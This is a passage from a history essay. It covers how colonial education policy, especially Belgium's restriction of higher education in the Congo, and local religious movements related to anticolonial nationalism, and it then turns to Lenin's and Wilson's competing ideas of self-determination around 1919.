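It is hard to tell from colonial records whether school itself changed people's attitudes, because those who went to school differed from those who did not. An experiment in independent Kenya provides better evidence. *Education as Liberation?* (Friedman, Kremer and colleagues, 2016) studied a scholarship competition for girls in Busia, a poor rural district in the west. A Dutch charity offered the competition in 34 randomly chosen primary schools, with another 35 schools as a comparison group. Girls who scored in the top 15 per cent won awards worth about 38 dollars over two years. Four to five years later, the researchers surveyed 1,387 young women from both groups of schools, by then aged 17 to 21.

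Women from the scholarship schools had better test scores, and 39 per cent of them had attended secondary school, compared with 30 per cent of women from the other schools. They knew more about politics and were less willing to accept that men may beat their wives and children. They were also less satisfied with Kenya's government and more likely to say that citizens should question their leaders. Girls who had little chance of winning a scholarship became less deferential to a similar degree, which suggests that the change came more from learning than from the scholarship itself.

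The lessons can hardly have taught rebellion directly. Friedman and colleagues describe Kenyan schools as authoritarian, with rote learning and corporal punishment. They also think that pupils who resist authority are more likely to leave such schools. If so, a simple comparison of educated and uneducated people would understate how much schooling increases resistance to authority. Their figures are consistent with this, although the experimental estimate is imprecise. Colonial schools were strict too, so the same bias may affect what historians infer from the many graduates who served their rulers loyally.

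However, the young women were no more likely to join community groups or to plan to vote, and no more confident that they could change anything. Support for political violence in a just cause rose from 23 to about 29 per cent, but a second way of measuring the same answers gave no clear result. If anything, the women grew more attached to their own ethnic group, even though the curriculum promoted Kenyan unity.

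The experiment makes it more plausible that colonial schooling weakened deference, but it gives no reason to think that schooling alone produced nationalist movements. Its subjects were rural girls nearing secondary school who lived under their own elected government. Most of the colonial graduates who entered politics were men with far more education, and they faced foreign rulers who excluded them by race. The experiment did not test what happens when a government educates people and then refuses them the positions they have qualified for. Some rulers feared schooling enough to limit it. Friedman and colleagues note that several American states restricted the education of slaves for fear of revolt, and that Belgian officials in Africa adopted similarly restrictive policies.

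## Could an empire prevent nationalism by withholding higher education?

Belgium went further than Britain or France in trying to run a colony without university graduates. It took over the Congo in 1908 from its own king, Leopold II, whose agents had killed and mutilated people to extract rubber. For the next half-century, Catholic missionaries taught large numbers of Congolese children to read, but very few learned more than a clerk or medical assistant needed to know. The Congo still became independent on 30 June 1960, before five of the eight territories of French West Africa, which would be surprising if nationalism depended on highly educated leaders.

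### Many pupils, few graduates

*The Lumumba Generation* (Tödt 2021) describes a school system in the Congo that offered primary schooling widely but secondary schooling to very few. One child in ten attended the first stage of primary school in 1926, and half did by 1946. In the 1930s the Congo's enrolment rate was 15 per cent, compared with less than 4 per cent in French West Africa. Pupils learned reading, writing and arithmetic in African languages, as well as hygiene, obedience and Catholic doctrine. Only about one in a hundred reached secondary school, where boys trained mainly as primary teachers, office clerks, foremen and medical assistants.

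A boy who wanted more than this could enter a seminary. The minor seminaries taught Latin and the humanities for six years, and the major seminaries added eight years of philosophy and theology. Only one in twelve seminary graduates went to work for the Church, and Tödt infers that some had pretended to have a vocation to get an education.

The Congo's first university, the Catholic University of Lovanium, opened in 1954 with 33 students, 11 of them Congolese, according to EHNE, an online encyclopaedia of European history. A state university followed at Elisabethville in 1956. By 1960 the Congo ranked sixth in Africa for primary enrolment, but only 0.1 per cent of its pupils and students were in higher education, a quarter of the share in the rest of the continent.

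Weiss (2012), in *The Congo's Independence Struggle Viewed Fifty Years Later*, considers it very misleading to say, as writers often do, that the Congo had only sixteen university graduates at independence. A political scientist who witnessed the events, he accepts that few Congolese had secular degrees and that none was a doctor, lawyer or engineer. But about 3,000 had attended seminaries by 1960, and more than 500 of them were priests. He rates their education above an average American bachelor's degree. That is probably too generous for the group as a whole, since by 1945, on Tödt's figures, five times as many Congolese had attended the minor seminaries, which were secondary schools, as the major ones. The correction still matters because former seminary students led the independence movement. They included Joseph Kasavubu, the first president, and Antoine Gizenga, the first deputy prime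 minister. The Church's mostly Belgian leaders forbade priests to take political office.

### How deliberate was the policy?

People often sum up Belgian policy in the slogan *pas d'élites, pas d'ennuis*, roughly "no elites, no trouble". In his introduction, Tödt quotes a version of it as a motto of European rule throughout Africa that contemporaries associated with the Belgians. He names no speaker or document there, so the slogan alone is poor evidence of a plan.

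Better evidence comes from the 1920s, when politicians in both of Belgium's governing parties saw educated Africans in the British and French empires taking up politics. They concluded that Congolese intellectuals would be open to communism and pan-Africanism, the movement for unity among people of African descent, and might turn others against Belgium. Tödt describes the decision not to educate such a group as conscious. The government also prevented nearly all Congolese from visiting Belgium and Belgian communists from visiting the Congo.

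Cost and missionary priorities had the same effect. The Belgian parliament had accepted the colony on condition that it would not burden the treasury, and missionaries were cheap teachers. Leloup points out in *Maintenir une hiérarchie des races ?* that the missionaries had too few people and too little money to convert the population, train workers and educate priests all at once. For decades they reserved general secondary education for future priests. Most missionaries came from Flanders, where they had resented the dominance of French, and preferred to teach in local languages. Many senior clergy and officials also believed that Africans were incapable of advanced thought.

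Lack of money explains much less after 1945. The colony's budget grew elevenfold in the first post-war decade as commodity prices rose. A ten-year development plan tripled spending on primary schools in 1949 and expanded secondary schools, but included no money for higher education.

A 1947 debate about the colonial army, the Force Publique, shows how closely fear and racism were connected. Africans in the army could not rise above sergeant-major, but its commander, General Gilliaert, wanted to send Congolese to the military academy in Brussels so that the army would have its first black officers within five to ten years. In the colony's advisory council, a mining director objected that life in Belgium would corrupt them, and a settlers' representative said that Africans were intellectually and morally unfit to be officers. Leloup traces the first objection to a doctrine of "white prestige".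 The authorities admitted mostly educated and well-off Europeans to the Congo, and feared that Africans who saw Belgian labourers, beggars and prostitutes would stop believing in white superiority.

Leloup found no discussion of African officers in the colonial ministry's files from 1908 to the Second World War. He hypothesizes that earlier mutinies had made the authorities afraid to train any. Officials may have found the idea of a black officer so strange that they never considered it.

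### The évolués

The war weakened Belgium's efforts to isolate the Congo. In 1943 several thousand Congolese soldiers arrived in Egypt, where they saw white privates doing the same work they did and met African troops from other empires who earned more. They asked to become officers, the first such request that Leloup found in the archives.

Educated civilians also began to make demands. In March 1944, a month after soldiers mutinied in the town of Luluabourg, a group of clerks and medical assistants there petitioned for a legal status that would set them apart from the "masses", as well as better living conditions and protection from insults. They were *évolués*, as the Belgians and French called Africans with a European-style education and way of life. The government banished the petitioners to remote areas but took their demands seriously. By one estimate, the colony had about 40,000 évolués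 in 1947, slightly more than its European population, and the administration could not work without them.

The government decided to create an elite that it could supervise. In 1945 it founded a magazine for évolués, the *Voix du Congolais*, and it encouraged them to form associations. Each association needed official permission and had to submit minutes of its meetings. Officials checked its office-holders against police records, supplied ready-made lectures, and could dissolve it at will. But they had too few staff to enforce these rules consistently. In 1953 a new official in Léopoldville, the capital, found that no one had fully updated the list of associations there since 1947.

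Tödt shows that the associations and the magazine put educated men from distant towns in touch. Over ten years the *Voix du Congolais* printed 550 reports of association news, and its editor became friends with one of its writers in Stanleyville, more than a thousand kilometres away. The government had thus funded some of the contacts that people need in order to coordinate. However, members discussed national politics very little, at least in print. Patrice Lumumba, a postal clerk in Stanleyville who became the country's first prime minister, was still praising Belgium's civilising mission in 1954.

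Two official schemes offered évolués the status they had asked for. From 1948 they could apply for a "card of civic merit", and from 1952 for *immatriculation*, a higher status that brought them closer to Europeans in law. Committees examined how each applicant lived and behaved, including his family life. A Belgian lawyer in Elisabethville complained that whites would struggle to pass the same tests. Successful applicants gained little. One official checking identity papers threw a man's card at his feet and called it worthless. The governor-general warned in 1952 that such behaviour was alienating the people Belgium would have to live with in future.

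According to Tödt, the évolués undermined colonial rule by working closely with it and turning its vague promises of equality into precise demands. Ferhat Abbas had followed a similar path in Algeria, from seeking French citizenship to demanding an Algerian state. The argument explains the politics of the évolués well, but it explains less about why millions of people with little schooling supported them.

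### From a thirty-year plan to independence

In December 1955 Jef Van Bilsen, who taught at a colonial institute in Antwerp, published a plan to prepare the Congo for self-government over thirty years. He allowed that much time partly because there was a shortage of educated Congolese, for which he blamed Belgium. Many Belgians thought the plan was recklessly fast.

Two Congolese groups responded with manifestos in 1956. First, Catholic évolués who published the magazine *Conscience africaine* accepted gradual emancipation on roughly Van Bilsen's thirty-year timetable and declared that the Congo should become a nation. ABAKO, an association that had begun by promoting the language and culture of the Bakongo people around Léopoldville, followed in August. Under Kasavubu's leadership, it rejected the timetable and asked for self-government at once.

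The government held its first town elections in December 1957, in Léopoldville and two other cities. ABAKO won most of the seats in the capital's African districts, and Kasavubu became mayor of one of them. Tödt finds that the elections also divided the évolués along ethnic lines. By then people in the Congo could see other colonies moving faster toward independence. In August 1958 Charles de Gaulle offered independence to France's African colonies in a speech at Brazzaville, across the river from Léopoldville. Lumumba helped found a party for the whole colony that October, and in December he attended a conference of African nationalists in Accra.

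On 4 January 1959 riots broke out in Léopoldville after the authorities banned an ABAKO meeting. Soldiers and police killed dozens of people. Within days King Baudouin promised independence but gave no date. Around the capital, people boycotted courts, markets and clinics until the colonial administration collapsed. At the end of 1959 Belgium still expected to hand over power in about five years. It invited Congolese politicians to a Round Table conference in Brussels in January 1960, expecting them to quarrel. Instead they formed a common front and secured independence for 30 June.

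Weiss explains why Belgium gave way so quickly. Its government had always told the public that the Congolese were content, and few Belgians were willing to make sacrifices for the colony. France's war in Algeria had shown them what might happen if they resisted independence, while de Gaulle's policy seemed to prove that a European state could grant independence and keep its influence. Belgium hoped that moderate parties would win the May elections, but Lumumba's party won the most seats.

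That result counts against the theory behind Belgian education policy, which was that a few intellectuals might turn a contented population against its rulers. In Weiss's account, the typical leader wanted to show that Congolese could run the existing administration as well as Belgians, but in many areas, especially the countryside, the typical follower wanted to destroy it. Some villagers stopped sowing their fields because they expected independence to bring them tractors.

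The lack of training did great damage after independence. The council had rejected Gilliaert's plan in 1947 but allowed him a secondary school for future soldiers, which opened only in 1954. Its first pupils were due to reach the Brussels academy in September 1961. After the Round Table the colonial minister hurriedly sent 17 Congolese candidates there, but at independence on 30 June the army still had no Congolese officers. A few days later General Janssens, its Belgian commander, wrote "before independence = after independence" on a blackboard, and the troops mutinied. Nearly all the Belgian civil servants fled, and Katanga, the richest province, declared itself a separate state on 11 July.

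Leloup considers the absence of African officers the main cause of the mutiny. He notes that Britain's former West African armies were still largely under British command at independence. But they had some African officers, so soldiers could see that promotion was possible.

### Did restricting education delay independence?

Ghana became independent in March 1957, more than three years before the Congo. A university college had opened there in 1948, and many Ghanaians had studied abroad. Kwame Nkrumah's party was calling for "self-government now" in 1949, seven years before ABAKO made a similar demand. Belgium's education policy may therefore have delayed open demands for self-rule. But Belgium also banned political parties and controlled what Congolese could publish, so the comparison does not show how much of any delay was due to schooling.

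Elsewhere, colonies with more higher education did not reliably become independent earlier. Sierra Leone, which had a college from 1827, became independent in 1961, after the Congo. In French West Africa, Guinea became independent in 1958, and Senegal and French Sudan did so together ten days before the Congo. The other five territories followed later in 1960. Many of French West Africa's educated leaders had spent the post-war years seeking equality with France, which the Congolese could not realistically expect from Belgium.

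Portugal restricted education even more severely. From 1940 it left most African schooling in Angola and Mozambique to Catholic missions, which taught mainly basic Portuguese, religion and manual work. An African who spoke Portuguese, earned enough and lived like a European could apply to become an *assimilado*, with the rights of a citizen. The 1950 census counted about 30,000 black assimilados among Angola's four million people, and fewer than 5,000 in Mozambique. Neither colony had a university until the early 1960s. Poverty was part of the reason, since about two-fifths of adults in Portugal itself could not read.

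Nationalist movements still formed in the Portuguese colonies, and a handful of graduates were enough to lead them. Because the colonies had no universities, ambitious students went to Lisbon, where many met at a government-sponsored hostel for students from the empire. Amílcar Cabral, an agronomist who led the independence movement in Guinea-Bissau, and Agostinho Neto, a doctor who became Angola's first president, both studied in Portugal. Eduardo Mondlane, the first leader of Mozambique's main liberation movement, earned his doctorate in the United States.

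The Congo and Portuguese Africa show that an empire could not rely on keeping its subjects out of university to prevent nationalism. Historians cannot tell from these cases how many years the policy gained, because they cannot observe the same colonies with universities and because both empires also restricted political activity in other ways. Differences in schooling do not easily explain why Angola and Mozambique became independent fifteen years after the Congo, since Belgium refused to fight a colonial war, whereas Portugal's dictatorship fought for thirteen years.

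## Did anticolonial thought come from the West?

Patrice Lumumba, Mohammad Hatta and Ferhat Abbas all attended European-run schools, and all three later demanded a nation-state of the European kind. Careers like theirs support the diffusion view, which holds that nationalism is a European model and that educated people in the colonies copied it. Elie Kedourie, a historian of the Middle East, wrote in *Nationalism* (1960) that nationalism was a doctrine Europeans invented at the beginning of the nineteenth century. Benedict Anderson gave more of the credit to the Americas, but he too thought that later nationalists had a ready-made model. If colonized people needed European ideas to reject European rule, an empire might have kept them quiet by withholding those ideas.

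### The inner domain

The Indian political theorist Partha Chatterjee thinks this view leaves colonized people with nothing to imagine for themselves. In *The Nation and Its Fragments* (1993), he argues that nationalists in Asia and Africa divided their world in two. In the material domain of government, economy and technology, they accepted that Europe was stronger and that they had to learn from it. In the spiritual domain of religion, language and family life, they considered their own culture superior and refused to let the colonial state interfere. They claimed sovereignty over this spiritual domain long before they contested control of the state. Histories of Indian nationalism that begin with the first meeting of the Indian National Congress in 1885 therefore start too late.

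Chatterjee's main evidence comes from Bengal, where a new middle class built up newspapers, literary societies and schools that the government did not control. Indian attitudes to British laws on family life also changed. In 1829 the reformer Rammohun Roy had defended a British ban on the burning of widows. In 1891 the government raised the age of consent for girls, married or not, from ten to twelve, and large crowds protested in Calcutta. Bal Gangadhar Tilak, a nationalist from western India, objected that foreigners had no right to reform Hindu marriage. Many nationalists did want to change family life, but they wanted to do it themselves, and the sovereignty they claimed over this inner domain meant, in this case, the authority of Indian men over Indian girls.

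The theory has limits, since the newspapers and associations of Bengal were themselves partly European imports, run by a small educated class. Historians can also easily read a later goal back into these people's work. In *Nation and Sovereignty*, Chatterjee (2022) concedes that their "sovereignty" was an aspiration, which he describes with the later nation-state in mind. Someone who marched against the law of 1891 did not necessarily want the British to leave. Chatterjee had also accepted much of the diffusion view in an earlier book. According to INFLIBNET's *Partha Chatterji on Derivative Nationalism*, he argued in 1986 that nationalists challenged colonial domination while accepting the ideas about modernity on which it rested.

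Tesser argues in *Rethinking the End of Empire* that most people under imperial rule, including most local elites, identified with a religion, a region or a social rank rather than a nation. In her account, distant officials assumed that varied kinds of unrest were nationalist and responded by recognising new states. If she is right, Anderson and Chatterjee both overstate how much nationalism there was in the colonies. Movements whose followers had little or no European schooling are a better test of whether anticolonial thought came from the West than the Bengali middle class, because they show what people could believe and organise without that schooling.

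### Four religious movements

The Mahdist movement in Sudan owed almost nothing to European political thought. Egypt had conquered the country in the 1820s and governed it through officials whom the Sudanese called Turks. These officials, some of whom were European Christians, collected heavy taxes, and in the 1870s they began to suppress the slave trade, from which many northern Sudanese had profited. In June 1881 Muhammad Ahmad, a respected Sufi teacher, announced that he was the Mahdi, the guided leader whom many Muslims expect God to send before the end of the world. He taught that the Turks had abandoned Islam and that believers had a duty to fight them.

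Muhammad Ahmad, who claimed to be the Mahdi, wrote to religious teachers and tribal leaders, and called on Muslims to leave their homes and join him, as the first Muslims had followed the Prophet to Medina. The authorities in Khartoum had religious scholars publish refutations and sent troops to arrest him. His followers defeated the troops with simple weapons, which many people took as proof of his claim. They captured Khartoum in January 1885 and killed Charles Gordon, the British general who held it for Egypt. The Mahdi died that June, but his successor ruled an independent state until 1898, when an Anglo-Egyptian army killed at least 10,000 of the state's soldiers at Omdurman and lost about fifty of its own.

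An uprising began in German East Africa, now mainland Tanzania, in late July 1905, when a few men pulled up cotton plants in a government field. Bachmann and Kemp (2021), in *Was Quashing the Maji-Maji Uprising Genocide?*, trace the anger behind it to a new head tax and to forced labour, mostly on cotton, for those who could not pay. A ritual leader named Kinjekitile Ngwale distributed *maji*, Swahili for "water". Rushohora (2015) describes how people sprinkled it on themselves, bathed in it or rubbed it in, expecting it to turn German bullets into water.

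The medicine gave people who had never fought together a reason to believe they could win. About twenty ethnic groups fought the Germans at the height of the war. Others sided with the Germans, including the Hehe, whose land German troops had laid waste only eight years earlier. Koponen (2010), in *Maji Maji in the Making of the South*, reports that some 16,000 warriors attacked the German fort at Mahenge on 30 August. They faced machine guns with spears, bows and old muzzle-loading guns. German forces also burned houses and fields because they believed only hunger would make the rebels submit. Bachmann and Kemp cite an official German figure of 75,000 African casualties and later estimates of 250,000 to 300,000. The Germans lost 15 white and 389 African soldiers.

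Simon Kimbangu, an African Baptist catechist in the lower Congo, used a European religion. The region had a history of Christian prophets going back to the old kingdom of Kongo, whose political ideas had once reached Saint-Domingue. In April 1921 he began to heal the sick in his village, Nkamba, and claimed to speak for the Christian God without permission from any missionary. He told people to destroy their ritual charms and give up polygamy, and he does not seem to have preached revolt. But thousands of people walked to Nkamba, employers complained that their workers had gone, and other prophets appeared, some of whom foretold the end of white rule.

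A Belgian military court sentenced Kimbangu to death that October. King Albert changed the sentence to life imprisonment, and Kimbangu died in prison in 1951. Belgian officials banished many of his followers to distant parts of the colony, where they made converts among people who might otherwise never have heard of him. The administration recognised the church in December 1959, six months before independence. It had limited higher education for decades because it feared intellectuals, but a mission-trained villager who drew on the Bible started one of the largest movements it faced.

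Sarekat Islam (Islamic Union), in the Dutch East Indies, mixed local and imported ideas more than the others did. It grew out of an association that Javanese batik traders formed around 1911 to compete with Chinese merchants. Under Tjokroaminoto, a former official with a Dutch-style education, it took up complaints about taxes, labour duties and arrogant officials. Islam united members of different languages and ranks but excluded the Dutch. The movement spread through newspapers and mass rallies. Some villagers treated their membership cards as charms, and some believed Tjokroaminoto was the "just king" of Javanese prophecy. By 1919 it claimed two million members, though the real number was probably much smaller.

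The Dutch allowed Sarekat Islam to operate, but in 1913 the governor-general refused to recognise it as a single organisation. He dealt with each branch separately, which made the movement harder to run from the centre. The government recognised the central organisation in 1916, and that year Tjokroaminoto asked for self-government in partnership with the Netherlands. After violent incidents in 1919 the government arrested many members, and a split with the communists weakened the movement further. Sukarno, then a schoolboy, lodged in Tjokroaminoto's house during these years and learned politics there.

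People in all four places could reject or defy European authority without having read European political theory. But most of them were not asking for a nation-state. The Mahdi intended to carry his reform to Egypt and Mecca, and his state ruled peoples who had never accepted him. According to Koponen, it is still uncertain what the Maji Maji fighters thought they were fighting for, because so much of the evidence comes from Germans who knew little of what was happening.

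### Al-Afghani and Gandhi

Two widely travelled writers turned objections to foreign rule into arguments that people in many countries could use. Jamal al-Din al-Afghani was born in Iran around 1838 but claimed to be Afghan, probably so that Sunni Muslims would listen to him. He argued that Europeans were conquering Muslim countries because Muslims had become divided and had neglected reason and science. Muslims could drive the Europeans out, he said, if they united and recovered the learning that had once made them strong. This programme, known as pan-Islam, gave Muslims in India a reason to support resistance in Egypt. In 1884 he and the Egyptian scholar Muhammad Abduh published an Arabic newspaper in Paris and posted it free to readers abroad. Britain banned it from Egypt and India, and it closed after eighteen issues.

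Al-Afghani's loyalties were flexible. In India he urged Muslims to cooperate with Hindus and called a shared language a stronger bond than religion. This makes him hard to classify as a religious thinker or a nationalist, and suggests he cared most about removing the British. He took Europe's strength seriously and wanted Muslims to acquire it.

Mohandas Gandhi rejected that aim. He wrote *Hind Swaraj* (Indian Home Rule) in ten days in November 1909, on a ship from England to South Africa. It is a dialogue between a newspaper editor, who gives Gandhi's views, and an impatient reader, who wants India to have its own army, navy and parliament, as Japan did. The editor replies that this would be "English rule without the Englishman". He regards the modern state, along with railways, lawyers and factories, as part of the problem. For Gandhi, *swaraj* meant both national self-government and self-control,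 because people who could not govern their own desires would only exchange one master for another.

The book also contains a theory of how empires last. Gandhi claims that Indians gave India to the English, who did not take it by force. In his account, Indians did this by trading with the English, serving them and bringing quarrels to their courts, and could end English rule by withdrawing that help. The government of Bombay banned the book in March 1910.

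Gandhi's *Hind Swaraj* is the strongest evidence that an anticolonial thinker could reject the Western state altogether, but he drew on Western thought to write it. Europeans or Americans, including Tolstoy, Ruskin and Thoreau, wrote all but two of the twenty works he recommended in an appendix. He combined Western criticism of Western civilisation with Hindu ideas of self-control and non-violence. Few Indian politicians wanted the society he described, and in 1921 Gandhi himself said he was working for parliamentary self-government because Indians wanted it.

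### Did early revolts lead to later nationalism?

If the refusal of foreign rule had local roots, the early revolts might have contributed to the mass movements that won independence. Other historians had argued that those revolts did not lead to later nationalism. Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher wrote in 1962 that armed resistance to European conquest was romantic and reactionary, and that more commercial societies came to terms with the Europeans and later produced a more skilful nationalism. The British historian Terence Ranger replied that most African states had tried both cooperation and resistance.

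Ranger (1968), in *Connexions between 'Primary Resistance' Movements and Modern Mass Nationalism*, argued that early revolts in East and Central Africa changed how white governments behaved, and that early and later opponents often overlapped and knew of one another. More ambitiously, he argued that the revolts created kinds of organisation and inspiration that later movements inherited. His main examples were Maji Maji and the risings of 1896–97 in what is now Zimbabwe, where he thought religious leaders had united groups that were normally hostile to one another.

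The evidence for this inheritance was thin. *African Resistance to the Imposition of Colonialism* (Ross 1979) reviewed later work on Zimbabwe, which found that the mediums of the Mwari cult, whom Ranger had seen as coordinators, did not carry messages between the rebels. Ranger admitted the mistake. *Rethinking resistance in African history* (Van Walraven and Abbink 2003) objects more broadly that historians who knew independence was coming had made every earlier protest look like a step towards it. By 1986 Ranger was writing only of a "continuity of resistance emotion".

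Memory did link early resistance to later nationalism, though people sometimes made the link long afterwards. Ross recalls that Nelson Mandela told the court at his trial how stories of his ancestors' wars had moved him as a boy. In 1956 Julius Nyerere, later Tanzania's first president, described the Maji Maji rising to the United Nations as a forerunner of his own movement. Yet Koponen finds that the rising figures little in how people understand their history in the areas where the fighting and starvation took place. In Zimbabwe the guerrillas of the 1970s called their war the second *chimurenga*, after the rising of 1896, and van Walraven and Abbink note that historians' books had helped to inspire their leaders. Ranger later attacked how Zimbabwe's ruling party used such history. Africa Is Country's *A homage to historian Terence Ranger* (2015) quotes his complaint that this "patriotic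 history" was hostile to historians' "disloyal" questions.

The connection is firmer in Sudan than in any of Ranger's main examples. The Mahdi's son Abd al-Rahman kept the loyalty of many of his father's followers, and in 1945 he became patron of the Umma Party, which campaigned for a Sudan independent of both Britain and Egypt. A family and a religious order had maintained this allegiance for sixty years, but the aim had changed from purifying Islam to founding a state with borders that Britain and Egypt had drawn.

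### What rulers did not hear

Rulers' records may understate how many people rejected foreign rule, because admitting it was dangerous. The political scientist James C. Scott developed a theory of this problem in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990). He calls what subordinates and rulers say to each other's faces the public transcript. The hidden transcript is the criticism that subordinates share among themselves in songs, jokes, rumours and prayers. *Thought Provokers* quotes his description of the rare moments when someone voices this criticism openly "in the teeth of power".

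Marxists in the tradition of Antonio Gramsci had argued that subordinate people obey because they come to share their rulers' values. According to *Analyzing peasant consciousness* (2009), Scott thinks that observers who reach this conclusion have often taken a public performance as sincere. His theory would explain why German officials were surprised in 1905, when they suspected a conspiracy and searched in vain for its masterminds. It also fits the enslaved Jamaicans who sang about Saint-Domingue in 1791 and the followers of Kimbangu who worshipped in secret for decades.

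Criticism that stayed hidden left no record, so it is hard to prove that people who obeyed were privately critical. Van Walraven and Abbink report that critics of the wider literature on everyday resistance were already complaining in 1986 that scholars counted foot-dragging, theft and migration as resistance and read political motives into them. A peasant who hid from the tax collector may only have wanted to keep his money. Tesser also sees good reasons to doubt that people who asked only for reform were secretly hoping for independence. Scott gives a convincing reason not to take silence for consent, but we can't tell from silence what people wanted instead.

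### The borrowed state

Opposition to foreign rule was largely home-grown. Colonized peoples found reasons for it in Islam, healing cults, the Bible and ordinary resentment of taxes and forced labour, and no empire could have removed all of these by censoring European books. The form in which they demanded self-rule was more often borrowed. Chatterjee points out that European empires brought the idea of exclusive sovereignty inside mapped borders to much of the world, through treaties that local rulers had no part in making. A movement that wanted other governments to accept its claim had to speak of nations, constitutions and rights, because diplomats recognised those terms and had no procedure for recognising a Mahdi.

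Nationalists who borrowed from the West still had room to invent. Independent India kept the outer borders Britain had left it after partition, but regional movements pushed the government to redraw the internal ones. The new states followed the major regional languages. Chatterjee notes that nationalists had first built a popular following in these languages.

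## Why did demands for self-determination erupt in several countries in 1919?

Between 1 March and 4 May 1919, mass protests against foreign rule or foreign privileges broke out in Korea, Egypt, India and China. Japan ruled Korea, and Britain ruled Egypt and India. China was an independent republic, but the victors of the First World War were about to give Japan rights over part of its territory. The historian Erez Manela connects the four protests in *The Wilsonian Moment* (2007), arguing that US President Woodrow Wilson had led people around the world to expect self-determination from the Paris peace conference, and that their hopes and later disappointment helped turn nationalist arguments into mass movements. Wilson had taken the term from the Bolsheviks, who had recently seized power in Russia and meant something more exact by it.

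### Lenin's right to secede

In *The Right of Nations to Self-Determination* (1914), the Bolshevik leader Vladimir Lenin insisted that self-determination meant the right to form a separate state. He reasoned that capitalism worked best in a large home market whose inhabitants spoke one language, so its growth produced national movements everywhere, including Asia. The Polish-born Marxist Rosa Luxemburg thought the right was an illusion because small states depended on the great powers. Lenin replied that she had confused political with economic independence, since even Russia depended on foreign capital.

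Luxemburg also objected that Marxists who recognised the right would be supporting the nationalism of the local middle class. Lenin compared it to the right to divorce, which people can defend without urging couples to separate. He thought the freedom to leave would make a union stronger, and wrote that ordinary people knew the advantages of a large state and would secede only if oppression made a shared life intolerable.

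In *The Socialist Revolution and the Right of Nations to Self-Determination*, Lenin (1916) wrote that self-determination required a nation to be free to campaign for secession and to decide on it by referendum. He demanded immediate freedom for the colonies, without compensation to their rulers, and told socialists to assist colonial rebellions. But he also told workers to put the overthrow of capitalism ahead of every democratic demand, including self-determination, and he wanted nations to merge eventually. In *The Other Political Issues Raised and Distorted by P. Kievsky*, he promised the colonies full freedom to secede but said socialists would advise the colonies' oppressed classes not to secede.

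In November 1917, the day after the Bolsheviks took power, Lenin included self-determination in a peace proposal. The proposal, reprinted in Lenin's *Second All-Russia Congress of Soviets of Workers' and Soldiers' Deputies*, rejected all annexations. It counted as annexed any nation that a stronger state held without its freely expressed consent, regardless of when it was conquered, how developed it was, or whether it lay in Europe or overseas. By that test, most of the British and French empires were annexed territory. The new government also began publishing the secret treaties in Russia's archives, including Britain and France's agreement to divide the Ottoman Empire's Arab lands.

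But Lenin was counting on a revolution in Europe. He told the delegates that "we are not living in the depths of Africa, but in Europe", where news could spread quickly. 1914-1918-online's *Decree on Peace* (2014) recounts that no European uprising followed, and that his government signed a punitive separate peace with Germany. The Bolsheviks recognised Finland's independence in December 1917, but the Red Army conquered independent Georgia in 1921. Lenin's theses of 1916 had allowed for this by ranking the revolution above the right to secede.

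The Bolsheviks turned more of their attention to the colonies in 1920, over a year after the protests of 1919 began. In *Report of the Commission on the National and the Colonial Questions*, Lenin (1920) told the Communist International, the Moscow-based union of communist parties, that the world consisted of many oppressed nations and a few oppressor nations. A British delegate had warned his commission that ordinary British workers would think it treason to help colonial rebels. The Communist International's *Theses on the National and Colonial Question* (1920) instructed communists to support anticolonial struggles but compete to lead them.

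### Wilson's consent of the governed

Wilson set out his own peace programme, the Fourteen Points, on 8 January 1918, while the Bolsheviks were negotiating with Germany. Wilson (1918), in *Bases of a General Peace*, called the voice of the Russian people more thrilling than any other in the troubled world. He did not use the word "self-determination" in this speech, although writers often say that he promised it there, including Sternfeld in *The Wilsonian Moment by Erez Manela (2007)* and the introduction to the National Archives' *President Woodrow Wilson's 14 Points (1918)*.

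In his fifth point, Wilson called for an impartial settlement of colonial claims, in which the interests of the population would have "equal weight" with the claims of the government concerned. He did not say who would judge those interests, which might differ from what the population wanted. He proposed an independent state for the Poles but only "autonomous development" for the peoples of Austria-Hungary and the non-Turkish peoples of the Ottoman Empire. Three days earlier, the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, had gone further by applying "national self-determination" to the colonies Germany had lost, though not to Britain's own colonies.

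Wilson took up the word "self-determination" on 11 February. In the Office of the Historian's *Address of the President of the United States* (1918), he called it "an imperative principle of action, which statesmen will henceforth ignore at their peril". He also said that peoples could now be governed only by their own consent. Near the end, however, he said that statesmen should satisfy only "well defined" national aspirations, and only as far as they could without causing conflicts likely to break the peace of Europe.

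In an interview with the Carnegie Council, Manela explains that Wilson used "self-determination" as a synonym for government by consent, an idea from the American Revolution that he had often invoked before. Wilson thought ordinary people were less likely than autocrats to start wars because they suffered the consequences themselves. He borrowed the Bolsheviks' word partly to weaken their appeal. A people could have self-determination in Wilson's sense without having its own state, but Lenin's sense required that it be free to form one.

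*The Wilsonian Moment*, a roundtable on Manela's book (Maddux, Aydin and colleagues, 2009), includes a disagreement about how far Wilson meant his principle to reach. Manela stresses Wilson's racism but thinks circumstances and allies did most to defeat his ideals. Odd Arne Westad, one of the reviewers, suspects Wilson was caught in his own rhetoric, and thinks he wanted self-determination at once for Bulgarians and Albanians but only in some distant future for Egyptians and Vietnamese. The February address fits Westad's reading better, since it dealt mainly with European quarrels. American policy in the Philippines also fits it better, since the United States still ruled there. Sternfeld notes that Americans justified that rule as preparation for self-government.

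### How the words travelled

The United States government publicized Wilson's speeches more widely than any government had publicized a peace programme before. Its wartime propaganda agency, the Committee on Public Information, opened offices abroad and supplied foreign newspapers with news, translations and pictures. According to the National Archives, the Allies used rockets and shells to scatter copies of the Fourteen Points behind enemy lines. In China, a translated collection of Wilson's wartime speeches sold very well.

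Newspapers and news agencies spread the speeches further by telegraph. Manela told the Carnegie Council that if crowds cheered Wilson in Rome, people in China could read about it within two days. Wilson landed in France in December 1918 and spent about six months in Europe, which gave newspapers a great deal to report. Readers in Cairo or Beijing could see that European crowds adored him and that his country had helped win the war, so they had some reason to think he could impose his views.

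Japanese censors controlled the press in Korea, but Koreans abroad sent news home. Korean students in Tokyo read about Wilson in Japanese newspapers, and emigrants in the United States and Shanghai started planning to send delegates to the Paris peace conference.

Manela's project began when he found in the archives what he calls an "avalanche" of petitions to Wilson and the peace conference. Few of the petitioners got near the conference. Syngman Rhee, later South Korea's first president, had known Wilson at Princeton, but the American government would not give him travel papers. Kim Kyusik reached Paris from Shanghai and presented Korea's case, but the conference ignored it. The Indian National Congress chose Bal Gangadhar Tilak as one of its delegates, but the British refused to let him go. He wrote to Wilson from London, and Wilson's secretary replied that the "proper authorities" would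 take up the question in due time. Two Indians did sit at the conference, but the British government had chosen them.

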